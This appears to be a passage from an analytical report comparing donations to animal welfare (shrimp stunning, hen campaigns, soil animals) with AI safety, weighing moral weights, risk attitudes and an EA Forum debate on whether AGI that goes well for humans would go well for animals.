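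Less is known about insects. A 2022 review by Gibbons and colleagues applied similar criteria and found the strongest evidence of pain in adult flies and cockroaches, but farms kill black soldier flies as larvae. Open Philanthropy described growing evidence that some insects may suffer, but said nobody knows whether they do.

### How shrimp stunning works

The Shrimp Welfare Project, a charity founded in 2021, tries to make the deaths of farmed shrimps less painful. At harvest, workers often dip crates of shrimps into ice slurry for a few seconds, which is not long enough to kill them, and the shrimps then suffocate or are crushed. The charity gives producers a machine that shocks the shrimps first. The charity's *What is Humane Slaughter for Shrimp?* says that the shock makes them unconscious within one or two seconds and that they then die in an ice bath.

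Shrimp Welfare Project's *Humane Slaughter Initiative* offers a stunning machine to producers who commit to stunning at least 1,900 tonnes of shrimps a year, or roughly 120 million animals. In 2024 each machine cost the charity $55,000, so one dollar paid for stunning about 2,000 shrimps in every year the machine ran. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Shrimp Welfare Project*, a 2025 review, reports eight machines in place and agreements for 17 in total, enough for about 3.3 billion shrimps a year. Seven of the 11 main UK shrimp retailers have also made welfare commitments. These commitments seem to matter a lot, since only one producer has signed up without a request from a retailer.

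It is less clear how well stunning works. *Behavioural and neurological profiles after electrical stunning and cold shock* (Somerville, Ellis and colleagues, 2027) measured brain activity in about 30 shrimps. Shrimps given only a shock lay still for minutes, but their brain activity returned to normal after about 20 seconds. When ice followed a strong shock, brain activity consistently fell below a tenth of normal, but when ice followed a weaker shock, it did so in only half of the animals. Ice alone also reduced activity to that level, in about 9 minutes at 0°C. At 2.5 to 5°C this took 28 minutes, and one shrimp in five never reached that level.

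Shrimp Welfare Project's *University of Stirling Study (2026)* presents these results as support for stunning followed by ice. Blary and colleagues find the benefit over ice alone ambiguous, because sufficiently cold ice works about as fast and nobody has shown that the threshold marks a loss of consciousness. A shrimp could also be paralysed and still feel the cold. But farms in hot countries struggle to keep ice slurry near freezing while adding tonnes of warm shrimps, so a strong shock followed by a proper ice bath is probably better than usual practice.

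### Why the estimate per dollar is so high

Grilo (2024), in *Cost-effectiveness of Shrimp Welfare Project’s Humane Slaughter Initiative*, estimates that each dollar spent on the programme has done as much good as 639 years of healthy human life. The same method gives cage-free campaigns 4.59 years per dollar, or 0.7% as much. The calculation for shrimps is

$$\underbrace{15{,}000}_{\text{shrimps per dollar}} \times \underbrace{1.37 \text{ years}}_{\text{pain avoided per shrimp}} \times \underbrace{0.031}_{\text{welfare range}} \approx 640 \text{ years}$$

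The 1.37 years is how much perfectly happy life it would take to make up for the pain that stunning prevents. It depends on these assumptions:

- Without the machine, 95% of the shrimps would suffocate in air and 5% would die in ice slurry.
- A suffocating shrimp spends 30 minutes in disabling pain and about seven and a half minutes in excruciating pain, the worst of the four grades.
- A stunned shrimp is in pain for half a second on average.
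- Disabling pain is 10 times as intense as a perfectly happy life is good, and excruciating pain is 100,000 times as intense.

The last assumption matters most. Seven and a half minutes of excruciating pain, at 100,000 times the intensity of happy life, offsets about 12,600 hours of happy life, whereas 30 minutes of disabling pain offsets only five. Nearly all of the estimated benefit therefore comes from a few minutes of excruciating pain, and nobody has measured how long that pain lasts. Grilo got the duration by assuming that the ratio of excruciating to disabling pain is the same in air as in ice slurry. If excruciating pain were only 1,000 times as intense as happy life, the estimate would fall from 639 years per dollar to about 7. The estimate for hens would fall too, so the gap between the two estimates would shrink by a smaller factor.

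The benefit of stunning shrimps also depends on how they would otherwise die. If all of them would have died in ice slurry, Grilo's estimate falls to 31.9 years per dollar, only seven times the figure for hens. *Contra Shrimp Welfare* likens the benefit of a stunner to quieting the squeaky carts at one Walmart for 20 minutes a year, assuming that the shrimps would otherwise spend 20 minutes in slurry.

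Animal Charity Evaluators estimates that each dollar spares about 10,000 shrimps a worse death, which is close to Grilo's 15,000. But it values the result at 48 "suffering-adjusted days", a unit that combines how long suffering lasts with how bad it is. Grilo's 639 years is about 230,000 days, nearly 5,000 times as many. The units differ, but most of the gap must come from how the two methods value a shrimp's death, because they nearly agree on how many shrimps a dollar helps. Animal Charity Evaluators gives its own figure only moderate weight. It rates the charity's other programme, which removes toxic sludge from ponds in India, at 729 suffering-adjusted days per dollar. Sludge affects shrimps for much of their lives, so it may do more harm than the way they die.

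### Whether the totals outweigh AI catastrophe

If farmed fish, shrimps and insects are as badly off as caged hens, relative to what each can feel, then by Rethink Priorities' 2023 median estimates, a year of farming them is as bad as losing about 10 billion years of healthy human life. A 5% chance that AI kills everyone has an expected loss of 16 billion such years, which would match the harm from 19 months of farming these animals or six years of farming chickens.

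The comparison holds surprisingly well even if the animals have low odds of being sentient. Starting from the shrimp figures in *Weighing Animal Welfare*, the table shows how long shrimp farming alone would have to continue to match the expected loss from AI, and how changing one assumption affects that duration.

| Assumption about shrimps | Weight | Years of farming to match |
|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of sentience, range from the book | 0.08 | 1.7 |
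| 1% chance of sentience, range from the book | 0.002 | 70 |
| 40% chance of sentience, range proportional to neurons | 0.0000004 | 350,000 |

Even if shrimps have only a 1% chance of being sentient, an animal advocate could still use the comparison. But if welfare is proportional to neuron count, shrimp farming is negligible beside AI risk. The large numbers therefore favour animals only if capacity for welfare falls much more slowly than neuron count, and counting more shrimps does not show that it does. The assumption that shrimps feel as bad as caged hens all their lives is also a guess.

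### What happens when soil animals count

Grilo now rejects the 2024 ranking because it left out effects on soil animals. Nearly everything a charity does changes how much farmland the world needs. Hens in barns move and eat more than caged hens, so cage-free eggs need more cropland. Cropland holds fewer soil animals than the wild land it replaces, about 1.4 million per square metre compared with 4.9 million. In Grilo's estimate, each dollar spent on cage-free campaigns improves about 11 years of chicken life and prevents 58 million years of soil animal life.

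Grilo guesses that soil animals' lives are bad on balance, and therefore that preventing those lives is good. How much this matters depends on how quickly welfare range falls as neuron counts fall. Grilo estimates welfare range by raising the neuron ratio to a power. Grilo tries 0.19, which matches *Weighing Animal Welfare*, and 1, which makes welfare range proportional to neurons, but prefers 0.5. The table gives the benefit to soil animals as a multiple of the benefit to those the work is meant to help.

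| Where the money goes | Power of 0.19 | Power of 0.5 | Power of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free campaigns | 77,800 | 1,150 | 1.5 |
| Broiler campaigns | 1.2 million | 18,000 | 23 |
| GiveWell's top charities | 263 million | 610,000 | 42 |

At Grilo's preferred power, a dollar spent on beef does over three times as much good as one spent on cage-free campaigns, because cattle need so much land. Saving human lives does even more good, since people who survive need food. Shrimp stunning was 139 times as good as cage-free campaigns in the 2024 estimate, but it becomes about 39 times worse because it hardly changes land use. Getting people to eat less meat tends to free up farmland, so Grilo thinks it usually does harm. *Animal farming impacts soil nematodes, mites, and springtails* estimates that Veganuary, which encourages people to try a vegan diet in January, harmed soil animals about 3,600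 times as much as it helped farmed ones.

But Grilo can easily imagine that nematodes have good lives, in which case every option in this comparison except shrimp stunning does harm overall. Leaving out nematodes and other animals with very few neurons can also reverse the result. If only ants and termites count and the power is 0.19, cage-free campaigns harm these insects 20 times as much as they help hens.

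### Whether this refutes the method

Grilo (2025), in *Debate*, argues that organisations using Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges should count soil animals or explain why they don't. This is a fair challenge to anyone who uses those ranges to argue for prioritising shrimp. A strange conclusion can still be true, and most people once found concern for chickens strange.

Grilo argues that the effect on soil animals can be enormous on average even if nobody knows whether it is good or bad, so the uncertainty doesn't make it cancel out. Suppose someone thinks there is a 51% chance that soil animals have bad lives and a 49% chance that they have equally good ones. The expected effect is then 2% of its full size, which at the middle power is still 23 times the benefit to the hens. If the odds shift to 49% and 51%, cage-free campaigns become harmful by about the same amount. No evidence about nematodes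 is good enough to decide between those two beliefs. A donor who can't choose between them is clueless about soil animals and can't use expected value to decide what to do for them.

The method seems sound enough for comparing animals that have been studied well, but not for extending a curve to worms with about 300 neurons, and the size of the effect comes mainly from that curve. Even the land-use part is rough, because Grilo relied on an AI model's guess about which habitats new farmland would replace. A donor can reasonably set nematodes aside until more is known about them, but should then also be cautious about shrimp figures that depend on similar guesses.

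### Small odds of sentience and small changes in risk

A donor to AI safety is betting on a much smaller probability than a donor to shrimp welfare. The chance of AI catastrophe may be around 5%, and the chance that shrimp can feel pain may be around 40%, but one donor changes the risk from AI very little. If $100 million of AI safety work lowered extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points, a $10,000 donation would lower it by one in 100 million. The same donation to shrimp stunning would almost certainly change how millions of shrimp die, and the main doubt is whether they can feel pain.

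The Shrimp Welfare Project can use only about $3.6 million a year in 2026 and 2027, according to Animal Charity Evaluators. To do as much good with that money by protecting people alive today, AI safety work would have to reduce extinction risk by the amounts below. These amounts are based on people having 40 years left on average, and on treating a suffering-adjusted day as a day of healthy human life, which is only a rough equivalence.

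| Estimate for shrimp stunning | Healthy years per dollar | Reduction in extinction risk needed from $3.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Grilo, mostly suffocation | 639 | 72 basis points |
| Grilo, ice slurry only | 31.9 | 3.6 basis points |
| Animal Charity Evaluators | 0.13 | 0.015 basis points |

Hardly anyone thinks $3.6 million could reduce the risk by 72 basis points, so the comparison strongly favours shrimp on the first estimate. The last estimate requires a reduction almost 5,000 times smaller, which some AI safety donors might think their money achieves. Even if the comparison favours shrimp, this one programme could absorb less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving is spending on AI in 2026.

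Counting future people favours AI safety, but anyone who lets large numbers decide must also count soil animals. At Grilo's preferred welfare ranges, one year of the world's soil animals' lives is as bad as losing between a sixth and nearly all of the 10<sup>14</sup> future human lives in Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate. An AI catastrophe would then matter most for its effect on soil animals, and nobody knows whether wiping them out would be good or bad. Donors who reject that conclusion can still support shrimp stunning or AI safety, but they need a reason to leave soil animals out. A single donation to AI safety will almost certainly make no difference, so distrust of tiny probabilities counts more against it than against shrimp stunning, while distrust of guesses about minds very unlike ours does the reverse.

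## What a dollar buys in chicken campaigns and in AI safety

Hens are a fairer test of the animal side than shrimps or worms, because researchers know more about their minds and the campaigns for them have a record. To compare hens with AI risk, both have to go into one unit, here a year of healthy human life. For cage-free campaigns the calculation is

$$\underbrace{10.4}_{\text{hen-years per dollar}} \times \underbrace{0.25}_{\text{welfare gain}} \times \underbrace{0.33}_{\text{moral weight}} \approx 0.86 \text{ healthy years per dollar}$$

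All three inputs are assumptions. The first is a fifth of the midpoint of Šimčikas's range, because Open Philanthropy thought the next dollar does about a fifth as much as the average one. The second is Rethink Priorities' illustration of how much a hen gains from leaving its cage, and the third is the group's 2023 median for chickens.

Grilo (2024), in *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare*, uses almost the same number of hens and the same weight but gets 4.59 healthy years per dollar, because Grilo puts the welfare gain at 1.36 instead of 0.25. On Grilo's scale, a year of nearly perfect happiness for a chicken scores 1, a year in a cage scores −1.69 and a year in a cage-free barn −0.33. A year in a cage can score below −1 because Grilo weights excruciating pain so heavily, as in the shrimp estimate. Some of the other inputs are rough too. Grilo raised the recorded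 hours of pain by half for caged hens and by a quarter for cage-free ones, to allow for problems the researchers had not yet counted. Grilo also made a small deduction because cage-free hens lay fewer eggs, and set its size by averaging guesses from ChatGPT and Claude.

### Where the two causes tie

On the AI side, assume that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive and that each would lose 40 healthy years. Removing one basis point of that risk then saves 32 million years in expectation. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* assumes 7.6 billion people losing 32.5 years each, which would make it about 25 million. Dividing the 32 million by the hens' 0.86 gives the price at which the causes tie:

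$$\frac{32 \text{ million years per basis point}}{0.86 \text{ years per dollar}} \approx \$37 \text{ million per basis point}$$

AI safety work does more good per dollar than the hen campaigns if it can remove a basis point of risk for less than $37 million, and less good if the cost is higher. The table changes one assumption at a time. In the rows that include future people, each person is assumed to live 70 healthy years.

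| Assumptions | Healthy years per basis point | Healthy years per dollar for hens | Cost per basis point at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 32 million | 0.86 | $37 million |
| Only people alive now, Grilo's welfare gain | 32 million | 4.6 | $7 million |
| Future people, with a 10% extinction risk every century | 700 million | 0.86 | $820 million |
| Future people, 10<sup>14</sup> of them | 700 billion | 0.86 | $820 billion |
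| Only people alive now, chicken weight of 0.029 | 32 million | 0.075 | $420 million |
| Only people alive now, chicken weight of 0.0023 | 32 million | 0.006 | $5.4 billion |

Discounting pledges for the chance that AI makes them irrelevant would roughly double each of these prices.

The calculation also leaves out the animals that would be farmed to feed the survivors. At the 2023 weights, and if all chickens are as badly off as the caged hen in the illustration, a year of chicken farming offsets about a third of the 8 billion years of human life lived in that year. Adding farmed fish, shrimps and insects on the same terms brings the offset to more than 8 billion years. Anyone who accepts those weights for every species therefore can't count human survival as a gain over the next few decades unless farming shrinks. Most people who compare the causes ignore this, and the omission favours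 AI safety.

### What a basis point costs

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a grant, so every estimate of what it costs to reduce AI risk by a basis point (0.01 percentage points) is partly guesswork. This cost is also easy to confuse with what the reduction is worth, but only the cost matters for choosing between causes. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, an economics paper, values an American life at about $10 million. At that value, reducing the risk to 330 million Americans by a basis point is worth $330 billion, but a government willing to pay that much might get the reduction for far less.

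From cheapest to dearest, the main published figures are:

- About $1 million. A commenter on SoGive's *Thresholds 1*, a post by a charity adviser, thought that work to slow AI down could easily be this cheap because so few people do it.
- $5.4 million. Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, divided the money available for reducing existential risk ($3 to $15 billion when the work was done, some years before publication) by the whole risk, put at 7% to 30%. This is a target for funders, since it supposes that the money would remove all the risk.
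- $6 to $30 million. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates that one extra career in the field removes 49 millionths of existential risk, or 10 millionths on a simpler model. The dollar figures assume that a career costs $3 million. The model also assumes that the risk from AI is above 20%.
- $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, with a median of $27 million. For this range Sempere guessed that the AI safety community had so far reduced the risk by between 0.01% and 2%, then divided by what its 300 to 10,000 people had cost over careers of three to seven years.
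- $34 to $340 million. One answer to *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), a forum question, assumed that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports AI safety, do 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants, and worked backwards. Its author called this a wrong method, since it starts from the conclusion.
- $100 million to $1 billion. Another answer to the same question was comfortable paying the lower price and leaned against the higher one. The respondent started from a project that funders had recently come round to, so these figures describe what funders accept and may be well above what the best work costs.
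- About $3 billion. Sempere imagined a project employing 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years that took the risk from 100% to zero. Anything dearer is probably a waste of money.

AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016) estimates the annual cost of reducing extinction risk at $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion, a range too wide to help anyone choose between causes. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, that works out to $200 million per basis point of risk reduction.

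The fourth estimate is the most useful, because it at least starts from real people and salaries. Its median is slightly below the $37 million at which AI safety and hen campaigns tie, but its range runs from a twentieth of that price to more than thirty times it. It also averages over past work, while the hen figure is for the next dollar. If the next AI dollar also does a fifth as much good as the average one, the median rises to about $135 million, and hen campaigns do nearly four times as much good per dollar as AI safety, counting only present lives. The discount for AI could be smaller, since Coefficient Giving thinks better models have made safety research more productive. But Sempere warns that the benchmark would need revising if a billionaire funded all the plausible technical work, and AI safety funding has grown enormously since then.

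The size of the budget gives another check. To match hens at $37 million per basis point, the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026 would have to remove 27 basis points, about a twentieth of a 5% risk, in one year. That seems optimistic, though not absurd. (Hen campaigns couldn't absorb $1 billion at their current rate of return either.)

The published figures fall on both sides of $37 million, so they don't settle the comparison for people who count only the living. Most are below $820 million, so AI safety usually does more good per dollar if future people count too, even with a 10% risk of extinction every century. Giving chickens a low moral weight also favours AI safety at most of these prices, even if future people don't count.

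Careers need a separate calculation because AI safety is shorter on people than on money. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* values an early-career researcher's work at a few million dollars a year in donations to GiveWell's charities, using inputs its author considers very conservative. Grilo estimates that those charities provide about 0.01 healthy years per dollar, so giving them $3 million would do as much good as giving $35,000 to hen campaigns. Some graduates could earn and donate that much, so for someone who accepts the 0.33, this conservative estimate doesn't establish that working on AI safety does more good.

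### Comparisons that include both causes

Laura Duffy's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, is the fullest published comparison. It covers cage-free campaigns, two kinds of shrimp work, malaria nets and four hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk. Two of these projects are "conservative", with a good chance of having some effect and little chance of backfiring. The other two are "risky", with a larger average effect but a lower chance of having any effect and more doubt about whether that effect would be good. In each pair, one project's effects last 100 to 1,000 years and the other's last 10,000 to 100,000.

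In the table, a score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good per $1,000, a score of 2 means at least 100, and a negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. Scores can be compared only within a column.

| Project | Plain expected value | Averse to making no difference | Averse to unknown odds | Averse to the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
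| Conservative, up to 1,000 years | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Risky, up to 1,000 years | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 |
| Conservative, up to 100,000 years | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky, up to 100,000 years | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 |
| Malaria nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By plain expected value, hen campaigns are level with the shorter-lived projects and lose to the longer-lived ones. They remain competitive in every column because hens are very likely sentient and the campaigns have visibly worked. Aversion to the worst outcomes also helps hen campaigns, because the model's bad outcomes include billions of hens suffering in cages as well as extinction.

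Duffy also ran a version that counts only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. Its figures imply that chicken campaigns and AI safety tie at roughly $100 million per basis point, or about $1.6 billion if a sentient hen's welfare range is only 1% to 4% of a human's. The $100 million figure is higher than $37 million mainly because this version includes the next few generations.

These models calculate what follows from a set of beliefs. They are not evidence about what any actual AI safety grant achieves, because Duffy chose the projects' effects and Rethink Priorities describes many of the inputs as guesses. The models also leave out diminishing returns.

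### Why Grilo moved from AI safety to animals

Until 2024 Grilo donated mainly to AI safety, with 78% of past donations going to the Long-Term Future Fund. Grilo then became sceptical of work on existential risk and concluded that the best opportunities were in animal welfare.

One reason is the argument of Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*. The usual calculation multiplies a cut in extinction risk by the value of the whole future. Grilo thinks this assumes too much, because preventing extinction in one decade may only make slightly better futures more likely, such as one in which humans die out a little later. If a pen goes missing from a desk, it is much more likely to be elsewhere in the house than on Mars. In the same way, Grilo expects the probability taken from extinction to go to nearby outcomes, with almost none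 reaching a future of 10<sup>52</sup> lives. Suppose the added probability shrinks exponentially as the value of the future, *v*, grows. Its contribution is then proportional to

$$v \times e^{-v}$$

which is practically zero for any enormous *v*. Grilo adds that the measurable effects of charity seem to fade within a few centuries at most.

In the comments, Fin Moorhouse offered the case of a healthy 22-year-old stranded on an island, whose only way out is a dangerous week on a raft. Someone who survived that week would probably live for decades. Owen Cotton-Barratt made a similar point: preventing a death in any period, however short, can add a lot to someone's life expectancy. This seems right for extinction, because once the danger passes, humanity regains whatever future it would otherwise have had. Grilo assumes the exponential decline and gives little reason to think that a civilisation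 that escapes one catastrophe will usually collapse soon afterwards. Repeated risk is a better reason for doubt, but the row with a 10% risk every century already allows for it.

Grilo's other reason, a very low estimate of extinction risk, matters more. Grilo guessed that the risk of human extinction was about one in 10 million per year over the next decade, or one in a million in total. Removing all of it would save 320,000 years of life among people now alive, which hen campaigns could match for about $370,000. At that level of risk, almost no spending on AI safety is worthwhile for those people. AI researchers' median estimate of 5% covers a longer period and includes permanent loss of power, but those differences can't explain such a large gap. Grilo also thinks that if AI did replace humans, the AIs would probably be suitable successors.

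Grilo bet on this belief in 2024 by sending €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. In return, Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI would very probably lead to doom, agreed to pay Grilo back €20,000 plus inflation if still alive at the end of 2027. Grilo planned to give the winnings to The Humane League.

Dickens shares Grilo's view of animals but reaches a different conclusion. In *Where I am donating in 2024*, Dickens is 90% confident that animal welfare today matters far more in total than human welfare, and equally confident that it is more neglected than existential risk, but still accepts the arguments for longtermism.

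### Wanting to make a difference

People who agree on every number so far can still choose differently because they disagree about how to treat risk. Rethink Priorities gives the example of choosing between a 99% chance of saving 10 people and a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The gamble saves more people on average (12 versus 9.9), but many people would take the safer option.

The report measures this attitude by asking how likely saving 1,000 people would have to be before someone preferred it to saving 10 for certain. For someone who maximizes expected value, the threshold is 1%. Someone who wants at least 3% would reject all the existential risk projects in the model. This mild preference has such a large effect because the discount grows as the probability shrinks. For example, raising each probability to the power 1.31 fits this person's preference, because it turns 3% into about 1%. The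 same rule makes a one-in-a-million chance count for about one-seventieth of its face value. Projects that might backfire fare even worse, because the rule gives extra weight to bad results.

The case for this attitude is that donors reasonably want to help somebody. A person who gives to AI safety for forty years will almost certainly prevent no catastrophe, and may make one more likely; Sempere notes that people close to the AI safety community helped create several leading AI companies. The case against is that the people and hens who need help don't care whose donation helps them, and donors who each play safe can do less good as a group. Suppose 10,000 donors each choose between saving one person for certain and an independent one-in-1,000 chance of saving 2,000. They save 10,000 people if they all play safe, but probably around 20,000 if they all gamble.

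That reply is weaker for AI than for most gambles, because there is only one future, so the donors' chances are not independent. Pooling donations improves the odds, but if $1 billion cuts the risk by 27 basis points, there is still a 99.7% chance that all of it together changes nothing.

By contrast, aversion to unknown odds counts heavily against risky AI safety projects, but conservative ones still score as well as hen campaigns or better. A donor who mainly worries that nobody knows the probabilities therefore has a reason to choose AI safety projects that are unlikely to backfire, rather than give up on the cause.

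### Refusing to let tiny probabilities decide

Some people accept ordinary gambles but stop following expected value when the odds are tiny. In Rethink Priorities' example, a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people and a one-in-100-billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion both save 12 people on average. But far fewer people would choose the second gamble over almost certainly saving 10.

The best reason to refuse is that nobody can estimate such odds. A stranger who promises to save a trillion people in exchange for a wallet can always promise more, and if the promised benefit grows faster than the listener's doubt, the listener has to hand it over. A commenter on the SoGive post suggests that the probability should fall faster than the benefit rises, so that the expected benefit shrinks towards zero. Applying this to AI removes the row with 10<sup>14</sup> future people and everything larger. That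 leaves present people and perhaps their grandchildren, which makes the comparison with hens close again.

It is hard to decide which probabilities are too small to count. At $37 million per basis point of risk reduction, a $10,000 donation has about a one-in-37-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, while $1 billion has about a one-in-370 chance. If people ignore anything below one in a million, they will treat the same work as worthless when 100,000 small donors fund it and valuable when one foundation does. Judging the field as a whole avoids this inconsistency, and the field is working on a risk of several percent, which is too large to treat as zero. But this supports only the claim that AI safety might prevent a catastrophe, and there must be separate evidence that trillions of people would live afterward.

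### Splitting the money between worldviews

A donor who can't decide between these views can split the budget between them. Suppose the donor thinks a chicken weight of 0.33 and the neuron-based 0.0023 are equally likely, and that a basis point costs $100 million. If the donor averages the weights, with the human's value fixed, the result is 0.17 and all the money goes to hens. If the donor splits the budget by worldview, half goes to hens and half to AI safety, because hens are the better buy at the higher weight and AI safety is at the lower one.

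The split does about 13% less good than giving everything to hens, using the averaged weight. That is a modest sacrifice to avoid a total loss if one view is badly wrong. But if a basis point costs $1 billion, the split does nearly 50% less good.

*How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, a philosophy article, argues that aversion to risk and to unknown odds can each justify dividing money between charities. If two charities each have an independent 50% chance of succeeding, giving to both raises the chance of doing some good from 50% to 75%. Splitting the money also prevents one view from determining how the whole budget is spent just because its numbers are enormous.

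But the shares can be arbitrary. If a donor divides "future people matter" into two slightly different worldviews and gives every worldview an equal share, the long-term future gets more money even though the donor has learned nothing new. Small donors also have less reason than foundations to split their giving, because a few hundred dollars won't exhaust the best opportunities in either cause and other people already fund both.

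Rethink Priorities launched a Cross-Cause Fund in May 2026 that builds this kind of judgement into a model, with settings for moral weights, attitudes to risk, discounting of the future and ways of combining ethical views. Donors can enter their own views in a companion tool, the Donor Compass. Grilo complained that the simple version offers too few low weights for animals. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, agreed that more could be valuable and suggested the advanced mode. The tie price moves from $37 million to $5.4 billion depending on that weight, so the missing options could easily change where a donor's money goes. The fund also excludes political giving because Rethink Priorities, as a charity, may not support or oppose candidates. A donor who thinks elections are the cheapest way to reduce AI risk therefore has to compare them with other options without the fund.

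## Whether animals would do well if humans keep control of AI

The comparisons so far treat AI safety mainly as a way to save people. But AI safety work would also help animals if a future under human control would be good for them, and harm them if that future would be bad. EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) collects a debate on this question, held from 23 to 29 March 2026 on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Readers used a slider to vote on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". *Best of*, the organiser's selection, counts 18 posts written for the week.

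### What the vote measured

Slightly more people disagreed than agreed. In a comment on the final vote, Steven Rouk described one cluster at "mostly disagree", another at "slightly agree" and a large gap around "mostly agree".

The votes are hard to compare because people were answering different questions. *Announcing*, the post that introduced the debate, used "probably" in the phrase "probably go well" to mean a 70% chance, so someone who thought animals had a 60% chance of doing well could vote to disagree. Dickens thought the chance was about 70% and wondered whether that meant voting in the exact middle. Buhler voted 0% to mean that nobody should believe animals would do well, but doesn't think anyone should believe the opposite either.

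Tremlett (2026) deliberately left "goes well" undefined in the discussion thread *AGI & Animals*. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a strategy researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, counted AGI as going well for humans if they end up at least as well off as they are now. For animals, he required the balance of good experiences over bad ones to improve meaningfully and the good to outweigh the bad. By these standards, a world that stayed the same would count as going well for humans but not for animals.

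Other people defined a good outcome for humans much more strictly. MaxRa, a commenter, read "goes well for humans" as including further refinement of human values. In the *AGI & Animals Symposium*, a live discussion held during the week, Lee Wall said that AGI would have gone badly for humans if present values became permanent or a few people gained all the power. These definitions exclude many of the futures that would be worst for animals, which makes the statement much easier to accept.

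Peter Wildeford distinguished two further readings. The first is whether the things that make AGI go well for humans also make it go well for animals. The second is what will probably happen to animals if humans do well by any route. Wildeford was more hopeful on the second reading, because a world in which humans do well probably has very fast economic growth, which would probably move society away from factory farming. But a donor to AI safety needs to know whether animals would do better with humans in control than with a misaligned AI.

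### Reasons to expect animals to do well

Most people would rather animals didn't suffer, but they also want cheap meat. If AI makes everything abundant, they may no longer have to choose. OscarD, another commenter, argued that what people ultimately value would then matter most, and that more people value animals' welfare than their suffering. Erich Grunewald compared this with the industrial revolution, which probably made many people worse off before it made them better off. Grunewald thinks that values have already improved, since people probably treat pets and working animals better than they once did, but that cheap factory farming has more than cancelled the gain. Meat may have little room left to get cheaper or tastier, whereas its substitutes have a lot, so the improvement in values could eventually outweigh the harm from factory farming.

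Hannah McKay of Rethink Priorities pointed out in the symposium that rich societies industrialised animal farming while reporting more concern for animals. Abundance would therefore help animals only if it made treating them well nearly free, not just affordable. That is plausible for food, but less so for wild animals, because many people want nature left as it is.

Better reasoning might also widen people's concern. *Which is better for sentient beings*, a 2026 post by Dickens, cites two surveys in which people who think about ethics for a living object to eating animals much more often than others do:

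| Group | PhilPapers survey (2020): eating animals is impermissible | Schwitzgebel and Rust (2016): eating meat is morally bad |
|---|---|---|
| General public or non-philosophers | 13% | 19% |
| Philosophers | 45% | 45% (excluding ethicists) |
| Ethicists | 54% to 57% | 60% |

Studying ethics may cause some of this difference, but people who already worry about animals may also be more likely to become ethicists. Schwitzgebel and Rust also found that ethicists ate meat about as often as other philosophers, so reflection seems to change opinions more than behaviour. An AI that acted on people's considered opinions would avoid this gap between opinion and behaviour, but people giving orders to an obedient AI might still want meat.

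Objecting to farms is also different from wanting to change nature. Dickens replies that people needn't see helping wild animals as a duty, as long as they agree that preventing suffering is good. Alistair Stewart of the Center for Reducing Suffering gave the example of hyenas eating a baby gazelle alive. Most people feel at least a little sad when they see this, and a powerful enough AI might prevent it while keeping the beauty and complexity of nature. Jo, an animal welfare worker in the same discussion, thought this goal was probably too niche for people to take up.

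### Why Dickens says 70%, with doubts

A decade ago Dickens expected an aligned AI to follow something like coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), meaning it would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought their values through. Dickens was fairly confident that such an AI would recognise factory farming as wrong and wild animal suffering as a big problem.

Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*, is much less sure, because alignment research has moved away from CEV. Companies now train AI models with human feedback and written lists of values, and nobody knows how a superintelligent system would weigh the items on such a list against each other. Companies may also rely on AI to solve alignment, in which case nobody can say in advance what the solution will be or whether it will be good for animals.

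Dickens still calculates a 70% chance that aligned superintelligence would be good for animals. The calculation gives humanity a 30% chance of getting more time, because AI progress stalls or because people agree not to build superintelligence, and it assumes they use that time to find a deep solution such as CEV. Dickens gives such a solution an 80% chance of being good for animals. There is another 15% chance that current techniques turn out to work, and Dickens gives those a 50% chance of being good for animals. Together these make

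$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.15 \times 0.50}{0.30 + 0.15} = 0.70$$

The remaining 55% consists of a 40% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone and a 15% chance that nothing dramatic happens. The 50% for current techniques mostly reflects ignorance. The assumption about extra time seems more doubtful, since people might waste that time. If only half of those delays led to a deep solution and people relied on current techniques in the other half, the total would fall to 60%.

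Dickens's *Which types of AI alignment research*, a post about how different techniques might affect animals and other sentient beings, places them on a spectrum, from getting AI to do what its users want right now to getting it to respect beings' preferences in general. Dickens thinks techniques nearer the second end are better for animals and more likely to work on superintelligence, which would make a future good for humans but bad for animals less likely. However, most researchers work nearer the first end, so if humanity survives, it may do so using the techniques that are worse for animals.

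### Why Eckerström Liedholm says 30%

Eckerström Liedholm expects AGI that goes well for humans to have roughly the values of an average person today. People tell pollsters that animals matter, but most buy meat from factory farms, and they care even less about rats and flies. If alignment means capturing these values accurately, an AI that largely ignores animals would count as aligned. Eckerström Liedholm cites a review of about 70 AI ethics guidelines and policy documents, only two of which mentioned animal welfare. Anthropic has since included animal welfare in the document that sets out its models' values.

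Human values may have little time to improve before AGI arrives. Eckerström Liedholm thinks it could arrive in roughly 5 to 25 years, and that an early arrival would be worse for animals. If values became fixed when AGI arrived, concern for animals would stop spreading. Animals could still do well if human values kept developing afterwards, or by accident, for example if cultivated meat became cheaper than farmed meat.

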